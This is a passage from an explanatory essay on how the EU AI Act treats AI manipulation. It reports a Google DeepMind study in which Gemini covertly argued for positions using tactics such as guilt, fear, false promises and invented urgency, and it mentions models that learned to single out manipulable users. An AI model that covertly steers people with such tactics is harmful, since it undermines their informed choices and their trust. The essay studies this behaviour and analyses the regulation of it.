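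Sewell Setzer would have been in a protected group, since the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups covers everyone under 18. A lonely adult would not be, because loneliness can affect people in any social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(a) might protect a lonely adult, but the authority would also have to prove that the system used a prohibited technique and that it impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

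A fixed list of groups is easier to apply than a general ban on exploiting weakness, but it does not fit well with how models learn. The models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated feedback identified manipulable users from the conversation itself, and such users might have nothing in common except how they write.

### What remains lawful persuasion

According to the European Commission, lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to judge it. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a company may use AI to match advertisements to customers' preferences. But a company would be manipulating a shopper if it secretly read her emotions to offer her more expensive products when she is most likely to buy. A language course may use subliminal techniques if it tells learners about them and they freely agree.

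Much ordinary advertising would not fit that description of persuasion, since few advertisements explain their aims or mention a product's drawbacks. But such advertising is illegal under Article 5 only if it also meets all the other conditions. For example, the chatbot that promoted sponsored books did so secretly, but its customers risked only a few dollars.

In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission considers this lawful because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Under Akbulut and colleagues' account of manipulation, the chatbot would still cause a process harm if users had not agreed to the method.

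### Who has to prevent it

The Act makes both providers and deployers responsible. A provider is usually the developer, but it can also be a company that commissions an AI product and sells it under its own name. The software firm behind Dana's text message might therefore be a provider even though another company trained the model. The seller of the filters might be a deployer if it decided how to use the product. A client may therefore have duties even if it only placed an order.

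The European Commission expects providers not to release a system that is reasonably likely to manipulate people in a prohibited way. Providers should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate, and rule out prohibited uses in their contracts. An open-source licence does not exempt them. Deployers must not use a system in a prohibited way or get around its safeguards, and they remain responsible even if the provider's terms forbade what they did. How much a provider or deployer must do depends on what it controls.

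A provider is not responsible for harm from causes outside the system that it could not have foreseen, such as a crisis in a user's private life that it did not know about. This defense resembles OpenAI's argument about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, and it is just as weak if the provider's own software has flagged the user's messages.

Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the rules can complain to a national authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed who enforces the rules. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, along with systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for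 most others, including a typical shop's chatbot that runs on another company's model.

The same regulation added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. It did not reword the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to a July summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators into sexualised images from tools such as Grok. Those cases concern what a system depicts, so they offer little guidance on when a sales pitch or a conversation becomes manipulative.

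### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

In 2023, Ward and colleagues kept the traditional requirement of intent when they defined deception by AI. Under their definition, a system deceives a person only if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that the system itself does not believe. Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid the question of what a model actually intends by defining manipulation in terms of behavior. They say a system manipulates people if it acts *as if* it were intentionally and covertly trying to change them.

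In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Tarsney (2024) argues against relying on intent at all. Even people who agree that models have intentions would struggle to say which ones a particular model has. The intentions of the humans involved may not help either, since a political campaign could send out generated falsehoods that nobody on its staff knew about. Treating a system as if it had intentions doesn't solve the problem, because it can push people steadily in one direction without behaving as though it had any coherent aim.

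Michael Klenk offers an alternative in a 2022 paper, calling manipulation "sometimes hidden, always careless". In his view, a manipulator tries to influence people without caring about giving them good reasons. A company that rewards its model for sales and never checks the model's claims would fit this description, even if it would prefer them to be true. Carelessness is also much easier to prove than a wish to mislead, because a regulator can ask what the company tested.

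The European Commission's position is close to Klenk's. It holds that a system can be "purposefully manipulative" under the Act without any human intending it, even though the wording suggests a person with a purpose. For instance, the system may have learned manipulative techniques in training. Incidental manipulation does not count if the provider took appropriate precautions against likely harm. In practice, a provider that never meant to manipulate anyone will often have to show that it was careful.

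The new bans on sexual images make a similar distinction. Under the European Union's rules, a deployer is responsible only if it used the system to make such images, while a provider is responsible if the images were a foreseeable result and it lacked reasonable safeguards. The same division makes sense for manipulation, because the deployer chooses a particular use and the provider mostly decides which risks to leave in place.

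### Judging by the effect on the recipient

Tarsney would judge a statement by its effect on the reader. He calls it deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. In these conditions, she has been shown all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think.

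Suppose Dana thinks there is a 30% chance that a filter would improve her water, but would say 50% after reading everything available. A message that raises her estimate to 60% is not deceptive on this question, because it leaves her 10 points from her considered view instead of 20. A message that raises it to 80% is deceptive, even if every sentence in it is true, because it leaves her 30 points away.

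Tarsney defends holding AI to a stricter standard than we apply to one another. People tolerate mild deception from advertisers and politicians because they expect it and because humans are roughly equal in their ability to persuade. AI could upset that balance by producing huge numbers of tailored messages, or by persuading very effectively without saying anything false. Rival persuaders may not offset each other if one party gets a better model a few months before the other. People may also come to rely on AI as heavily as Tarsney relies on his navigation app, which could easily route him past a particular restaurant.

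Later experiments support part of this case. Models have outperformed champion debaters, partly by making far more claims than a person could. But eight weeks of covert argument about basic income changed very little, so neither scale nor trust guarantees influence.

One objection is that the same sentence would be acceptable from a human copywriter but not from a model, although it affects Dana in the same way. The best answer is that a copywriter cannot hold a million conversations at once. This is a good reason to regulate mass persuasion more strictly, but some human campaigns are also very large, and a small shop's chatbot may talk to only a few dozen people.

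A more serious problem comes from Tarsney's wish to avoid paternalism. He does not want developers or governments to decide what is rational, so he does not assume that the person in semi-ideal conditions reasons well. If a man would still believe that vaccines are poison after reading all the evidence, then an accurate message that persuades him otherwise is deceptive by this definition. The definition also allows a guilt trip that gets someone to exercise, if she would endorse the exercise on reflection. It seems odd to call the first message deceptive but not to call the second manipulative.

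Tarsney also estimates that testing a single model against this standard would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce new versions. He therefore proposes separate AI systems that would attach missing context to generated text, and a requirement to disclose the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. He concedes that this requirement would be hard to enforce if powerful models were widely available. Disclosure would still have exposed the instruction in Otto's system prompt.

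### Two kinds of instructions, ten thousand people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured manipulation by counting manipulative tactics in a model's replies and by checking whether people changed their views or behaviour. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, personal finance and health.

Participants gave an initial opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly arguing for a particular answer. One version of the model had instructions to manipulate them, and the other had only the covert goal and instructions to be honest.

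Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus (or its local equivalent) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could stake a bonus on an investment plan, and in the health ones, they could exchange a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

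The tactics came from the list that El-Sayed and colleagues had drawn up. After consulting outside experts, the researchers chose eight:

- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- making false promises
- applying pressure to conform
- inventing urgency or scarcity

The researchers used another language model to detect these tactics in the replies about policy, the only subject on which they had checked its output against human ratings. It detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of those from the model with only a covert goal. A deployer that gives a model a hidden aim and tells it to be honest should therefore still expect some manipulation.

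### More manipulation, but not always more influence

| Subject | Compared with the cards | Manipulative instructions compared with only a covert goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions strengthened and reversed more opinions, and got more people to act in principle | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions strengthened and reversed more opinions, and got more people to stake money | Strengthened more opinions; no significant difference in reversals or money staked |
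| Health | Only manipulative instructions reversed more opinions; the covert goal alone strengthened fewer than the cards did | Reversed more opinions |

On policy, the model with manipulative instructions used these tactics more than three times as often as the covert-goal version but was not detectably more influential. The two versions may still have differed in persuasiveness, and the manipulative one did better on a finance measure and a health measure. Many people in the covert-goal group probably also received a manipulative reply. If such replies had occurred at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations in that group would have contained at least one, compared with about 84% in the manipulative-instructions group.

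The individual tactics did not show a consistent pattern either. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their views or do what the model urged. People were more likely to change their views in conversations where the model maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues did not assign the tactics at random or adjust these results for the number of comparisons. The model may have used guilt mostly when someone was already resisting, in which case guilt would look less effective than it is.

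Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how far a model will change what people think or do. A developer that reduced the rate from 30.3% to 8.8% would have spared its users a good deal of process harm, but it could not claim on this evidence that the model was less able to sway them politically.

### What the tests can prove under the Act

A count of tactics can help to show that a system used a manipulative technique, and an experiment like DeepMind's can help to show that it changed behaviour. But researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a model would, so an authority has to infer this from the product, its users and how much they could lose. The evidence on behaviour may also not apply in the EU, because none of the three countries in the experiment is a member, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two showed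 a significant difference. A test based on the average person needs evidence from the people the system will address.

The Act applies when significant harm is likely, even if no one has been hurt yet. It doesn't cover manipulation whose likely harm is small, however disrespectful the method. Consumer law covers much of this when a company is selling something, but not when a chatbot secretly argues for a policy, as in the basic income experiment. The European Commission accepts that impaired decision-making can include the way people form opinions, but a slight change in someone's view of basic income is hardly a significant physical, psychological or financial harm.

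A high threshold makes sense when the penalty can be 7% of a company's turnover and people disagree about what manipulation is. A rule for lesser wrongs would need smaller penalties and a clearer definition of what it prohibits. The ban on sexual images shows that the EU can prohibit something without requiring proof of significant harm in each case, but such an image is much easier to recognise than a guilt-trip. A ban on secret instructions to persuade people would be more practical than one on manipulative language in general, because an inspector could read the system prompt without classifying every reply or proving its effect on anyone.
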